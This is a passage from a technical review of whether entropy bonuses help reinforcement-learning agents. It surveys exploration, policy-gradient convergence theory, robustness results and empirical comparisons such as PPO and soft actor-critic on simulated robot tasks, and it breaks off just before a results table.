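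At the start of training, the states where a policy is random can be the ones the agent knows little about, because it rates all untried actions equally. But a policy also stays random forever in states where the agent has learned that its choice makes no difference. And it can be nearly deterministic where the agent is badly wrong. For example, the robot goes right 99.99% of the time at τ = 0.1 because it hasn't found the large coin.

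An entropy reward can even make new places look unattractive. If a table's estimates start at 0, an unvisited state with 18 actions has a soft value of τ ln 18, or 0.029 at τ = 0.01, which is one step's worth of entropy. A familiar room full of useless buttons has a soft value of 2.89, because the agent has learned that it can collect entropy there indefinitely. (In soft actor-critic, too, entropy can inflate the rewards.)

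The entropy reward helps when an agent already knows of several promising options. Haarnoja and colleagues designed soft Q-learning for such cases, in which an ordinary agent may commit to one option too early. If two passages look equally good and one later turns out to be blocked, an agent that has kept using both will find out sooner. The reward keeps the agent trying options it already knows about but doesn't direct it to look for new ones.

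### Random actions and evenly visited states

An agent can instead maximise the entropy of the states it visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, define this as

$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\log d_\pi(s),$$

where d_π(s) is the share of its time that an agent following policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted.

Maximising action entropy leads to very different behaviour from maximising state entropy. On a 20 × 20 deep-sea grid, a policy that maximises action entropy chooses both buttons with equal probability, and the boat reaches the bottom right cell once in about 524,000 episodes. A policy that maximises state entropy visits all 20 cells of the bottom row equally often, so it reaches that cell once in 20 episodes. To do so, it must go right with high probability along the diagonal, which lowers its action entropy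 there.

Hazan and colleagues find such a policy by repeating a few steps. Their algorithm estimates how often the agent visits each state, gives the highest rewards to the states it visits least, trains a new policy on these rewards, and adds that policy to a mixture with a small weight. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one policy from the mixture and follows it until the episode ends. The reward for rarely visited states is in effect a novelty bonus, so the method is directed exploration despite the word "entropy" in its name.

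For S states and A actions, they proved that the agent gets within ε of the maximum entropy in a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{S^3}{\varepsilon^6},$$

ignoring logarithms (ε here is the permitted error). This is polynomial, though hardly practical, since the second term alone is 10^12 for 100 states and an error of 0.1. The proof also relies on optimism, because the agent treats states it has not tried often enough as if they gave the highest possible reward.

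In small experiments with a simulated car in a valley, a pendulum and a four-legged robot, the method spread the agent's visits across states more widely than random actions did. The robot experiment used soft actor-critic to train each new policy. The reward for rare states directed the robot toward them, while the action entropy inside soft actor-critic only helped it learn how to get there. The experiments didn't compare the method with other kinds of directed exploration.

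Visiting states evenly is still different from seeking knowledge. An agent that maximises state entropy keeps returning to every part of its environment long after it has learned all there is to know, and it spends as much time in parts irrelevant to its task as in relevant ones. Hazan and colleagues intended the method for an agent that has no reward to pursue yet. VAPOR also includes the entropy of state visits, but weights each state and action by the agent's remaining uncertainty, so the agent stops returning to places once it has nothing more to learn there.

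## Does entropy help by making optimisation easier?

An entropy bonus could be useful even if it never helps an agent discover anything new. An agent that learns a policy directly updates the policy's parameters to try to increase its average total reward. That optimisation can be hard even when the agent knows the value of every action, and an entropy bonus may make it easier. This is probably the best defence of entropy bonuses, because nothing in the previous section refutes it.

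### Why a nearly certain policy learns slowly

A policy over a fixed list of actions usually has the softmax form, in which π(a) is proportional to exp(θ(a)). Training changes the numbers θ(a), called logits. With a single state and an average reward of J, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - J\bigr),$$

as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show. The trouble comes from the factor π(a). However good an action is, its logit barely moves while its probability is close to 0.

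Suppose action A pays 1, action B pays 0, and the policy takes A with probability p. The gradient for A's logit is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half but only 0.0001 when p is one in 10,000. Adding entropy with weight τ changes it to

$$p(1-p)\left(1 - \tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The table shows how many updates the policy needs before it chooses A half the time, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.4.

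| Starting probability of A | Gradient without entropy | Updates without entropy | Updates with τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 140 | 80 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 12,500 | 4,800 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1.25 million | 350,000 |

Entropy helps, but it doesn't remove the factor p(1 − p), so the plateau remains. In *Beyond Exact Gradients*, Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021) plotted the landscape of a similar two-action problem with an entropy weight of 1 and found it very flat at the extremes.

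The bigger benefit is that entropy keeps the policy from moving so far onto the plateau. Suppose a run of misleading samples makes B look better than A by 1. Without entropy, B's probability keeps rising towards 1. With τ = 0.2, the policy stops when A's probability is 0.67%, and it can recover from there in only about 110 updates once the samples are right again.

With three actions, a policy can get stuck without any misleading samples. In an example from Mei and colleagues, the actions pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The second-best action's logit at first rises over four times as fast as the best one's, because its probability is five times as high. The policy shifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to shift away from it. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to optimal after 100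 updates.

### Looking at the landscape

Ahmed and colleagues studied the landscapes of larger problems by perturbing the policy's parameters. From a setting θ, they took a small step of length α in a random direction d, then the same step backwards, and recorded the two changes in average reward, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. If the landscape is roughly quadratic near θ, then

$$\Delta^+ - \Delta^- = 2\alpha\,\nabla J\cdot d, \qquad \Delta^+ + \Delta^- = \alpha^2\, d^{\top} M d,$$

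where M is the matrix of second derivatives. The difference gives the slope in that direction and the sum gives the curvature. If both steps lose reward in every direction tried, θ is probably on a peak. If neither step changes anything, it is on a plateau.

Their first test was a 5 × 5 grid much like the robot's, with a smaller reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They computed the gradients exactly, which removed sampling noise, but about 25% of random starts still ended at the smaller reward. The landscape there was almost flat, and none of the directions they sampled led uphill until they added an entropy term, after which many did. When they added entropy and reduced its weight during training, no run ended at the smaller reward.

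They then used three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, with Gaussian policies whose standard deviation σ they fixed by hand. A noisy policy's score is an average over many slightly different behaviours, which can smooth out dips and cliffs in the landscape. To compare the policies fairly, they switched the noise off when measuring performance.

This smoothing showed in Hopper and Walker, where the curvature fluctuated less during training when σ was large, and the best learning rate was ten times higher at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. Noisier training also led to final policies with 2 to 8 times the reward. At one poor solution in Hopper, 84% of the sampled directions curved downwards with σ = 0, but with σ = 1 nearly all the curvature was too small to detect. The straight line from there to a good solution then went uphill all the way, although this was not true of every pair of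 solutions tested.

In HalfCheetah, by contrast, learning was somewhat faster with more noise, but the landscape hardly changed, and all values of σ led to similar final rewards. The three robots have similar mechanics, so this difference would have been hard to predict.

The evidence is good where smoothing appears, but it comes from five runs per setting and from linear policies with hundreds of parameters. In a large neural network, random directions in parameter space could easily miss the few that matter. The robot experiments also set the noise directly instead of using an entropy bonus to produce it.

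### Convergence rates with exact gradients

Mei and colleagues proved how fast softmax policy gradient converges when the states fit in a table and the gradients are exact. Without entropy, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward after t updates is at most of order 1/t. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so a better analysis could not improve the rate. With an entropy reward, the gap shrinks as exp(−Ct) for some constant C, which is called linear or geometric convergence. Cutting the gap to a tenth then takes a fixed number of extra updates, compared with about ten times as many updates in total without entropy.

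However, the second gap is the distance to a different policy, the one that is best for reward and entropy together. That policy earns somewhat less reward than the true optimum.

In the two-action example without entropy, the best policy always takes A. This requires an infinite difference between the logits, and the gradient fades as the policy gets closer. With entropy, the best difference is 1/τ, which is finite, and the gradient near it stays large enough for the policy to converge at a geometric rate. But entropy speeds up the move towards A only while A's probability is below one half. Above that, it pulls the policy back towards equal probabilities.

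A smaller τ brings the target closer to the true optimum but weakens the guarantee, because C depends on the smallest probability the policy gives to any action. Even with the largest step size the theorem for bandits allows, its bound takes at least 75 updates to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) for τ = 0.2, and at least 11,000 for τ = 0.1.

To reach the true optimum, the agent must eventually drop the entropy bonus. Mei and colleagues analyse an agent that uses entropy until the best action is also the most probable one, and then switches it off. After the switch, the agent again approaches the optimum at a rate of order 1/t, but this no longer depends on a favourable starting policy. The entropy stage can take on the order of e^(1/τ) updates, which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1, ignoring constants. They also consider lowering τ gradually, but have only partial results and a conjecture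 that this can converge faster than 1/t.

How bad can things get without entropy? The 1/t bound hides a constant, and Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that it can be enormous. For discount factors γ above 0.96 and enough states, they constructed problems on which plain softmax policy gradient needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,S^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

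updates to get within 0.07 of the best value, averaged over states. Here S is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. No state has more than three actions, the policy starts out uniform, and the gradients are exact.

The states in these problems form a chain, and each state's learning time is at least on the order of the learning time two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Until the other states are learned, a state's best action looks bad and keeps losing probability, so a longer delay leaves the policy further out on the plateau.

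Li and colleagues take this as a hint that policy gradient needs a better update rule or some regularisation, such as entropy. But neither their theorem nor the geometric rate shows that entropy would fix the problem. With γ = 0.96 and rewards between 0 and 1, two actions can differ in value by about 25. At τ = 0.2, the regularised optimum then takes the worse action with probability about e^(−125), and the guaranteed rate would be correspondingly slow.

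Switching to a better update rule, natural policy gradient, does fix the problem. It measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change, which cancels the factor π(a) for a softmax policy. In the two-action example, with the same step size of 0.4, the difference between the logits grows by 0.4 per update whatever p is. Starting from p = 1/10,000, the policy reaches even odds in 24 updates instead of 12,500.

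Cen and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with entropy converges geometrically to the regularised optimum, a result that Ding and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite. The number of updates doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only polynomially with 1/(1 − γ). But natural policy gradient avoids the exponential time even without entropy. According to the comparison in Li and colleagues, it then needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to get within ε of the optimum. Adding entropy improves the dependence on ε, though again for a slightly different target. PPO is based on natural policy gradient, so an entropy bonus may do less to make its optimisation easier.

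These results apply to tabular problems. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the geometric rate to continuous states and actions. The proof assumes that the policy's logits are linear in some features, that these features can represent the regularised values, and that the policy follows the exact gradient continuously instead of in steps.

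### What changes when the agent has to sample

None of these theorems is about exploration, because an exact gradient is calculated from the true value of every action, including actions the agent has never tried. If the robot in the grid started with a uniform policy and exact gradients, its first update would already favour going down, because the calculation includes the large coin it has never seen. Mei and colleagues also assume that an episode can start in any state, which they call "sufficient exploration". They acknowledge that the exploration that entropy encourages is "not sensitive to epistemic uncertainty".

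A real agent has to estimate the gradient from its own episodes. If it takes action A once in 10,000 episodes on average, a batch of 100 episodes has a 99% chance of not including A, and such a batch carries no information about A's reward. The entropy term still pushes A's probability up, because the agent can compute that term without taking any actions, but this push is also weak on the plateau. At τ = 0.2, it adds only about 0.0002 to the gradient.

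Ding and colleagues proved that sampled gradients can nevertheless reach the regularised optimum. Their algorithm starts with large batches, which reduce the noise enough to follow the weak gradient on the plateau, and switches to small ones near the optimum, where the landscape is more curved. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to get within ε of the optimum, ignoring logarithms. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many samples, so the algorithm loses the geometric convergence seen with exact gradients. The bound also grows exponentially with other problem constants, and the proof again assumes that an episode can start in any state.

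Deep reinforcement learning is even further from the exact case. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* that the gradient estimates in leading methods correlated poorly with the true gradient, and that the objective these methods optimise did not match the true reward landscape.

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, show with small example problems that an entropy bonus can have two separate effects. It can remove suboptimal local maxima from the objective, and it can make sampled gradients more likely to point in a direction that increases the objective.

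In the first, a car starts in a valley and gets more reward if it crosses a hill into a deeper valley. The policy has only two parameters, how strongly it steers towards the target and how noisy it is, so the return can be plotted against both. The plot has two peaks, with returns of 71.8 and 62.2. The table compares a bonus for the entropy of the actions with a bonus for the entropy of the positions the car visits.

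| Bonus | Weight | Peaks | True return at the highest peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 71.8 |
| Action entropy | 0.01 | 2 | 71.4 |
| Action entropy | 0.1 | 2 | 69.1 |
| Action entropy | 0.5 | 1 | 64.1 |
| Position entropy | 0.05 | 2 | 71.8 |
| Position entropy | 0.1 | 1 | 71.7 |
| Position entropy | 1 | 1 | 68.6 |

Action entropy removes the false peak, but at the weight that does so, the policy at the remaining peak earns hardly more return than the policy at the false one. Position entropy removes the false peak with almost no loss of return, but it is much harder to compute, and Bolland and colleagues had to estimate it by simulation for every setting of the parameters. Reducing the weight of action entropy during training might still lead the policy to the higher return, as it did in the grid.

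A high entropy weight is especially harmful in tasks that leave little room for error. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found that agents with an entropy reward can fail on control problems that need precise, nearly deterministic behaviour, including some that agents without the reward learn to solve.

The second problem is a corridor of 15 tiles with a reward of 100 at the far end. The agent chooses left or right, moves only 30% of the time, and has a single parameter, its probability of going right. The landscape has one peak, at always going right, so it needs no smoothing. But an agent that mostly goes left almost never sees the reward, so a gradient estimated from eight episodes of 100 steps is nearly always zero. Either kind of entropy makes the estimate more likely to point in the correct direction.

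This does help exploration, but action entropy can at most turn an agent that mostly goes left into one that moves at random. In this corridor, a random agent succeeds about once in 60 episodes, so roughly one batch in eight contains a success. In deep sea with N = 20, it would succeed about once in a million episodes.

### Robustness

Entropy might also improve the final policy by making it more robust to unexpected changes. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved versions of this old claim for changes to the rewards and to how the environment responds to actions.

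For rewards, they proved that a policy's reward plus entropy equals, up to a constant, the least it could earn if an adversary altered the rewards within certain limits. In their simplest example, two actions pay 2 and 1, and the entropy weight is 1. Let the adversary lower the two payments by d₁ and d₂, where a negative number means an increase, as long as

$$e^{d_1} + e^{d_2} \le 2.$$

The adversary can leave both rewards unchanged. If it lowers one by 0.5, it must raise the other by at least 1.05, and it can never lower either by as much as ln 2, or about 0.69. A policy that always takes the first action has an expected reward of 2 without changes, which the adversary can reduce to about 1.31. The Boltzmann policy takes the first action 73% of the time. Its expected reward is 1.73 without changes and never falls below 1.62, the best worst case of any policy.

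A smaller entropy weight τ gives less protection. With A actions, the same kind of adversary can lower a reward by at most τ ln A, which is 0.029 for 18 actions and τ = 0.01. A policy gains little from being robust only to changes this small.

The theorem about dynamics comes with a bigger condition. To guarantee good results on a reward r when the environment changes, the agent has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward:

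$$\bar r = \frac{1}{H}\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(s'|s,a).$$

Here H is the horizon, r must be positive, and the last term is the entropy of the next state. The agent can ignore that term only if the environment is equally unpredictable everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. An agent that runs soft actor-critic on its ordinary reward therefore has a robustness guarantee for some other reward, but not for that one.

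The guarantee covers environments in which no likely transition has become too unlikely. The permitted change is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode, so a larger entropy weight again protects against larger changes. The theorem does not cover a new wall that makes a previously possible movement impossible, because the theorem's measure of change then becomes infinite.

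In the experiments, agents trained with an entropy reward coped even with some changes of this sort. A simulated robot arm trained with the reward had learned to push a puck to a goal by many routes, and it often got the puck past a new barrier. An agent trained without the reward used a single route and nearly always hit the barrier. In a peg-insertion task, both kinds of agent succeeded when the hole moved slightly. Only the agent trained with the reward succeeded when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 cm in the worst direction, and both failed beyond that.

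The most direct test of the theory varied only the entropy weight. All the agents pushed the puck well when nothing disturbed it, but when it was knocked aside mid-episode, only the agent with the largest entropy weight could handle the bigger knocks. The comparisons with ordinary agents are harder to interpret because those agents used a different algorithm, TD3, and learned deterministic policies. The benefit could therefore have come from the entropy reward or from training a stochastic policy, which an entropy cost can also produce.

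## Do entropy bonuses improve results in simulated robot control?

The theorems don't settle whether an entropy bonus raises the scores of neural-network agents. Several large comparisons have tested this on simulated robots, mostly in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In its standard tasks, an agent must make a body run. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid is a human figure. The agent sets the torque at each joint and earns reward at every step, mainly for moving forward.

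### The entropy cost in PPO

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran the largest comparison in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They trained over 250,000 agents on the five tasks above to test which of more than 50 design choices matter in on-policy algorithms like PPO, which learn from data the current policy has just collected.

Changing one choice at a time can mislead, because the best entropy weight may depend on, for example, the learning rate. But when the researchers set every choice at random, the agents barely learned. The researchers therefore sorted the choices into eight groups, randomized one group at a time, and kept everything else close to standard PPO.

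One group covered regularisers, which are extra terms that keep a policy from going to extremes. It used 4,000 sampled configurations for each task. Some had no regulariser, some had one with a fixed weight, and others had a constraint whose weight adjusted automatically to keep, for example, the policy's entropy above a threshold. The fixed entropy weights ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003. The other regularisers penalised the policy for moving away from its previous version or from a standard normal distribution.

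The researchers trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, for one million steps (two million for Ant and Humanoid). A run's score was its average reward over tests spread throughout training, so runs that learned faster scored higher. A configuration's score was the median of its three runs. The researchers compared two options by the 95th percentile of the scores under each, which is roughly the score someone could expect from trying 20 random configurations and keeping the best. This is a better guide than the average, which includes many configurations with hopeless learning rates.

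Andrychowicz and colleagues found no evidence that any regulariser helped significantly on four of the five tasks. On HalfCheetah, all the constraints helped, and the entropy constraint helped most, but its threshold made little difference. If keeping entropy above a certain level were useful, the level ought to matter. The researchers suspect that the benefit came from the start of training, when the constraint's weight is still high. The weight starts at 1, over 300 times the largest fixed entropy weight they tried.

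A rough check on the size of the effect is to compare this experiment with their experiment on optimisers, which used no regularisers. The 95th percentile on HalfCheetah was 1,870 with regularisers in the mix and 1,124 without. On the other four tasks, the two figures differ by less than 10%. (The experiments also varied different settings, so not all of the gap on HalfCheetah need come from regularisation.)

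They offer two explanations for the lack of benefit. The first is that PPO's clipping already limits how far the policy moves in one update, which makes penalties on movement redundant. The second, which is the one that applies to entropy bonuses, is that a well-chosen initial policy may already explore enough. They had found that the initial policy matters a great deal. Shrinking the weights of its last layer, so that the first actions centre on zero in every state, raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. An initial standard deviation of 0.5, which is a lot of noise for actions that range from −1 to 1, worked best on every task except Hopper, where larger values did better.

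A third reason is probably that the robot earns reward for every bit of forward movement, so it can improve its gait through small random changes. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which the agent has to find a distant reward.

The test may also have put entropy bonuses at a slight disadvantage. The agents drew actions from an unbounded Gaussian and clipped them to the permitted range, so a policy could increase its entropy by widening its distribution without producing more varied behaviour. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention that an entropy bonus might work better if the actions were squashed smoothly into the range, which limits entropy.

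### Entropy against ordinary weight penalties

Besides making actions more random, an entropy bonus might help by stopping the network from fitting its recent data too closely. In other areas of deep learning, the most common tool for this is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared network weights.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, compared the two on nine robot tasks with four algorithms: A2C (a version of A3C whose parallel copies update in step), TRPO (PPO's predecessor), PPO and soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic already uses entropy, so they added an extra entropy term to its policy update. They ran each combination with five seeds. They counted a regulariser as an improvement if its average score minus one standard deviation was above both the average score without it and a minimum level for the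 task.

| Algorithm | Tasks improved by entropy | Tasks improved by L2 |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| TRPO | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| PPO | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Soft actor-critic | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Total | 16 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

With five seeds, a useless regulariser would pass this test by luck about one time in ten, assuming normally distributed scores. Liu and colleagues first picked the best of several strengths, which makes a lucky pass more likely. Entropy bonuses passed 7 of 9 tests with A2C, far above that rate, but the 2 of 9 they passed with PPO could easily be luck, which fits the null result from the study of 250,000 agents. A2C may benefit more because it lacks anything like PPO's clipping, so a few large updates can make its policy nearly deterministic.

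When they repeated the comparison on five of the tasks with randomly chosen training settings, entropy's advantage with A2C disappeared and L2 did slightly better. With PPO, the average standardised score was the same with entropy as with no regulariser. However, at the strengths they chose in the main comparison, neither entropy nor L2 ever made results clearly worse.

Their most informative case is PPO on Humanoid.

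| Regulariser | Final score | Policy entropy | Size of the policy's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,485 ± 302 | −10.3 | 30.7 |
| Entropy | 3,805 ± 349 | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| L2 | 8,148 ± 335 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

The entropy bonus made the policy much more random but hardly changed the score. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, made the policy even more random without rewarding randomness, and it more than doubled the score. Randomness alone therefore can't explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues conjecture that small weights make the network less prone to overfitting and easier to optimize.

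### Reward inflation

Unlike the entropy cost, the entropy reward gives an agent an incentive to change the length of an episode. The agent collects entropy at every step until the episode ends, so it gains by prolonging the episode when its entropy is positive and by ending it early when its entropy is negative, which is possible with continuous actions. Yu and colleagues call both effects reward inflation.

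They demonstrate it on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, each step costs 0.05, and the episode ends only when the agent reaches the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right only if the number is at least 0.8. A uniformly random choice from this range has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. With an entropy weight τ of 0.2, each random step that doesn't finish the episode is worth

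$$0.2\times\ln 2 - 0.05 \approx +0.09.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever yields a return of about 8.9, while going straight to the end yields roughly −1.5, because the agent has to keep its actions within a tenth of the range, where its entropy is negative. The best policy under the entropy reward therefore avoids finishing, although the task was to finish quickly.

Soft actor-critic with τ fixed at 0.2 made almost no progress on this chain. When it adjusted τ automatically, it eventually succeeded every time, but only after τ had fallen so far that the agent no longer gained by wandering. Yu and colleagues tried two remedies, and both solved the chain quickly. One removes the entropy reward and keeps only the entropy cost. The other keeps the reward but subtracts its running average, so that it averages zero and an extra step brings no automatic gain. When they changed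 the chain so that the episode continued after the agent reached the right end, all three versions did equally well, as expected from the explanation.

A two-legged walker showed the same fault in a more natural setting. The robot can earn 300 by crossing rough ground and loses 100 if it falls, which also ends the episode. After about a million steps of training with the entropy reward, it learned to do the splits, which let it collect that reward without moving or falling until the time limit of 1,600 steps. The entropy reward had faded by about 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at two million. Even when automatic tuning of τ removes the incentive for a bad habit, the agent may still have to unlearn it.

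### Soft actor-critic without the entropy reward

Yu and colleagues then compared the versions on 26 control tasks, with nine seeds each and τ tuned automatically from a starting value of 1. The table compares the results of ordinary soft actor-critic with those of the version that had only the entropy cost.

| Task family | Tasks | Effect of including the entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that reaches, pushes, slides or lifts | 4 | Much worse at pushing and lifting |
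| Walkers, lunar lander and racing car (Box2D) | 4 | Worse on both walker tasks |
| MuJoCo running | 4 | Almost none |
| DeepMind control suite | 8 | Much worse on three, almost none on five |
| Reaching goals without breaking safety limits | 6 | Slower learning, and trouble keeping within the limits on pushing tasks |

Reward inflation can't directly explain the robot arm's results, because those tasks have no end state. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes. As τ falls, the entropy part of every value estimate shrinks, so the critic has to keep correcting its estimates. The entropy reward may also be large enough to obscure the task's reward. Subtracting the running average should fix the first problem but not the second. In the pushing task, the agent then did as well as the version with only the entropy cost, which suggests the first cause. In the lifting task, it improved but still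 did worse than that version, so both causes probably contributed.

The entropy reward made almost no difference on the four running tasks, which come from the original evaluation of soft actor-critic, so they are poor evidence that the entropy reward explains the algorithm's success. Tests on these tasks alone would also not have shown the harm it does elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the entropy cost plays "a major, if not entire, role" in good exploration and performance. Their evidence is indirect, because every version they compared included it. They did find that starting τ at 0.1 instead of 1 hurt the cost-only version on the harder walker task, which suggests that a strong entropy cost early in training helped there. On the MuJoCo tasks, even the entropy cost may be unnecessary. *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) reports that ordinary noise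 added to the actions can match maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on those benchmarks.

They also checked whether removing the entropy reward made policies less robust, as the theorem by Eysenbach and Levine might suggest. An agent learned to cross an 8 × 8 area while avoiding two penalty zones, then had to cross it with a new L-shaped obstacle. Over 500 episodes, its average score was 9.46 with the entropy reward and 9.68 with only the cost. The best possible score without the obstacle is about 10.3. In a second test, they fixed τ at 0.1 and scored policies on the adversarial rewards from the theorem. The agents with only the cost again held up well, even though they had never trained on the entropy reward. The obstacle test shows that a policy can be robust without the entropy reward, but it covers only one small task, so it doesn't show that this is true in general.

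### Giving entropy a shorter horizon

Removing the entropy reward is not the only way to limit the damage. Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, kept it but made it look less far ahead. Their method extends PPO and TRPO, which learn from the advantage A(s, a), the amount by which an action beats the policy's average in that state. It estimates a second advantage for entropy alone and adds the two:

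$$\tilde A(s,a) = A(s,a) + \tau\,A_{\mathcal H}(s,a).$$

In its simplest, one-step form, the entropy advantage is

$$A_{\mathcal H}(s,a) = -\log\pi(a|s) + \gamma_{\mathcal H}V_{\mathcal H}(s') - V_{\mathcal H}(s),$$

where V_H is the entropy the agent expects to collect from a state onwards, and γ_H is a discount factor that applies only to entropy. If γ_H is 0, future entropy drops out, and the method pushes the policy in the same direction as an entropy cost. If γ_H equals the ordinary discount factor, the method has a full entropy reward. Values in between give the agent some incentive to head for states where it has several good options, but less incentive to wander for ever.

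In a small maze, the agent has to cross an empty room, and the shortest route takes 10 steps. The table shows the average number of steps the agent took after training.

| Entropy weight τ | Entropy added straight to the reward | Separate estimate, γ_H = 0.99 | Separate estimate, γ_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| 0.003 | 148 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.004 | 206 | 252 | 11.8 |

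When entropy was simply added to the agent's reward, a small change in the entropy weight τ turned an efficient agent into one that wandered around the room. The efficient agent, at τ = 0.002, was almost deterministic, so no tested weight produced a policy that was both varied and efficient. Estimating entropy separately, with a discount factor of γ_H = 0.9, produced such a policy at all three weights. At τ = 0.004, a separate estimate with γ_H = 0.99 didn't prevent the wandering, so the improvement at that weight came from the shorter horizon of γ_H = 0.9.

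Choe and Kim report that their method improved on PPO and TRPO in four MuJoCo tasks, in which they replaced the continuous torques with a fixed set of values. Their clearest numbers, however, come from 16 Procgen video games with randomly generated levels. *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, the version published in 2025, reports an average normalised score of 0.54 on unseen levels, compared with 0.42 for PPO with an entropy cost, over ten seeds. They set the entropy discount factor, γ_H, to 0.8, so the agent counted at most about five steps' worth of future entropy.

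This is evidence that an entropy reward can work better than an entropy cost, although Yu and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. But part of the gain may come from tuning, because Choe and Kim chose their settings using three of the games, including BigFish and Dodgeball, which had some of the largest gains.

*Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) compares PPO without entropy to three versions that add it in different ways, using MuJoCo tasks. The version with a full entropy reward did about as well as the other entropy versions, or possibly better. It behaved quite differently from another version with the same settings and a similar update rule, so a result for "PPO with entropy" may not hold for another implementation.

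### Tasks that need precise control

Zhang and colleagues use a simple two-step problem to show how an entropy reward can make an agent fail at tasks of this kind.

The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a demanding state, where it earns 1 if its next action is between −0.1 and 0.1 and loses 20 otherwise. A positive number takes it to a hopeless state, where it loses 1 whatever it does. An agent that can control its actions precisely should choose the demanding state.

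Now add an entropy reward with τ = 1. For continuous actions, the soft value of a state is an integral over the actions, which gives

$$V_{\text{demanding}} = \ln\bigl(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\bigr) \approx -0.61, \qquad V_{\text{hopeless}} = \ln\bigl(2\,e^{-1}\bigr) \approx -0.31.$$

With the entropy reward, the hopeless state looks better because the agent can act fully at random there. The exact best policy under that reward would go to the hopeless state about 57% of the time. A Gaussian policy has only one peak, so it can't split its choices between the two halves of the action range as precisely. Soft actor-critic put that peak in the middle of the wrong half and lost almost every time. PPO, with no entropy bonus, learned to choose the demanding state. More training would not help soft actor-critic, because it had already learned the correct behavior for a reward that includes entropy.

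With these rewards, the ranking reverses only if the entropy weight τ is above about 0.87, and weights in practice are usually much smaller. But the bonus lost by acting precisely grows with the number of controls. Keeping one control within a tenth of its range reduces the bonus by τ ln 10 per step, compared with acting uniformly at random. For a drone with four rotors and τ = 0.2, the total loss is 1.84 per step, which could easily outweigh the task's own reward.

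Zhang and colleagues also proved that this can happen in any problem with continuous actions. Adding suitable states to the problem can leave the truly best policy unchanged while making the best policy under the entropy reward as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. The entropy reward therefore offers no general guarantee of good behaviour, though the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in real tasks.

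One study compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six tasks, with five seeds each. Soft actor-critic had an entropy bonus with weight τ = 0.2, and PPO had none. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast car along a path, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at Hopper, balancing a two-link arm, and getting round a wall to reach a goal. In the drone task, soft actor-critic learned quickly when it controlled only thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to set all four rotor speeds, while PPO succeeded.

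Entropy helped in the wall task. The agent earns reward immediately for moving towards the goal, loses 200 for hitting the wall, and earns 500 for reaching the goal. PPO's policy settled in front of the wall and became less random, until it no longer tried the moves that would have taken it around. Soft actor-critic stayed random enough to find those moves. PPO had no entropy bonus, so adding an entropy term to its loss might have been enough to get it past the wall.

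The two algorithms differ in much more than entropy, so comparing them can't show that entropy caused the failures. Two further tests give stronger evidence. In the first, Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic without entropy on the same data that soft actor-critic had collected. At a moment when the car was about to leave its path, the critic with entropy favoured an action that took it further off. The critic without entropy favoured steering back, as PPO did. The data therefore contained enough information to choose well, but including entropy in the value estimates made the worse action score higher.

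In the second test, soft actor-critic could switch to the values without entropy in any state where the two critics clearly disagreed. In the table, higher scores are better and the ranges are standard deviations.

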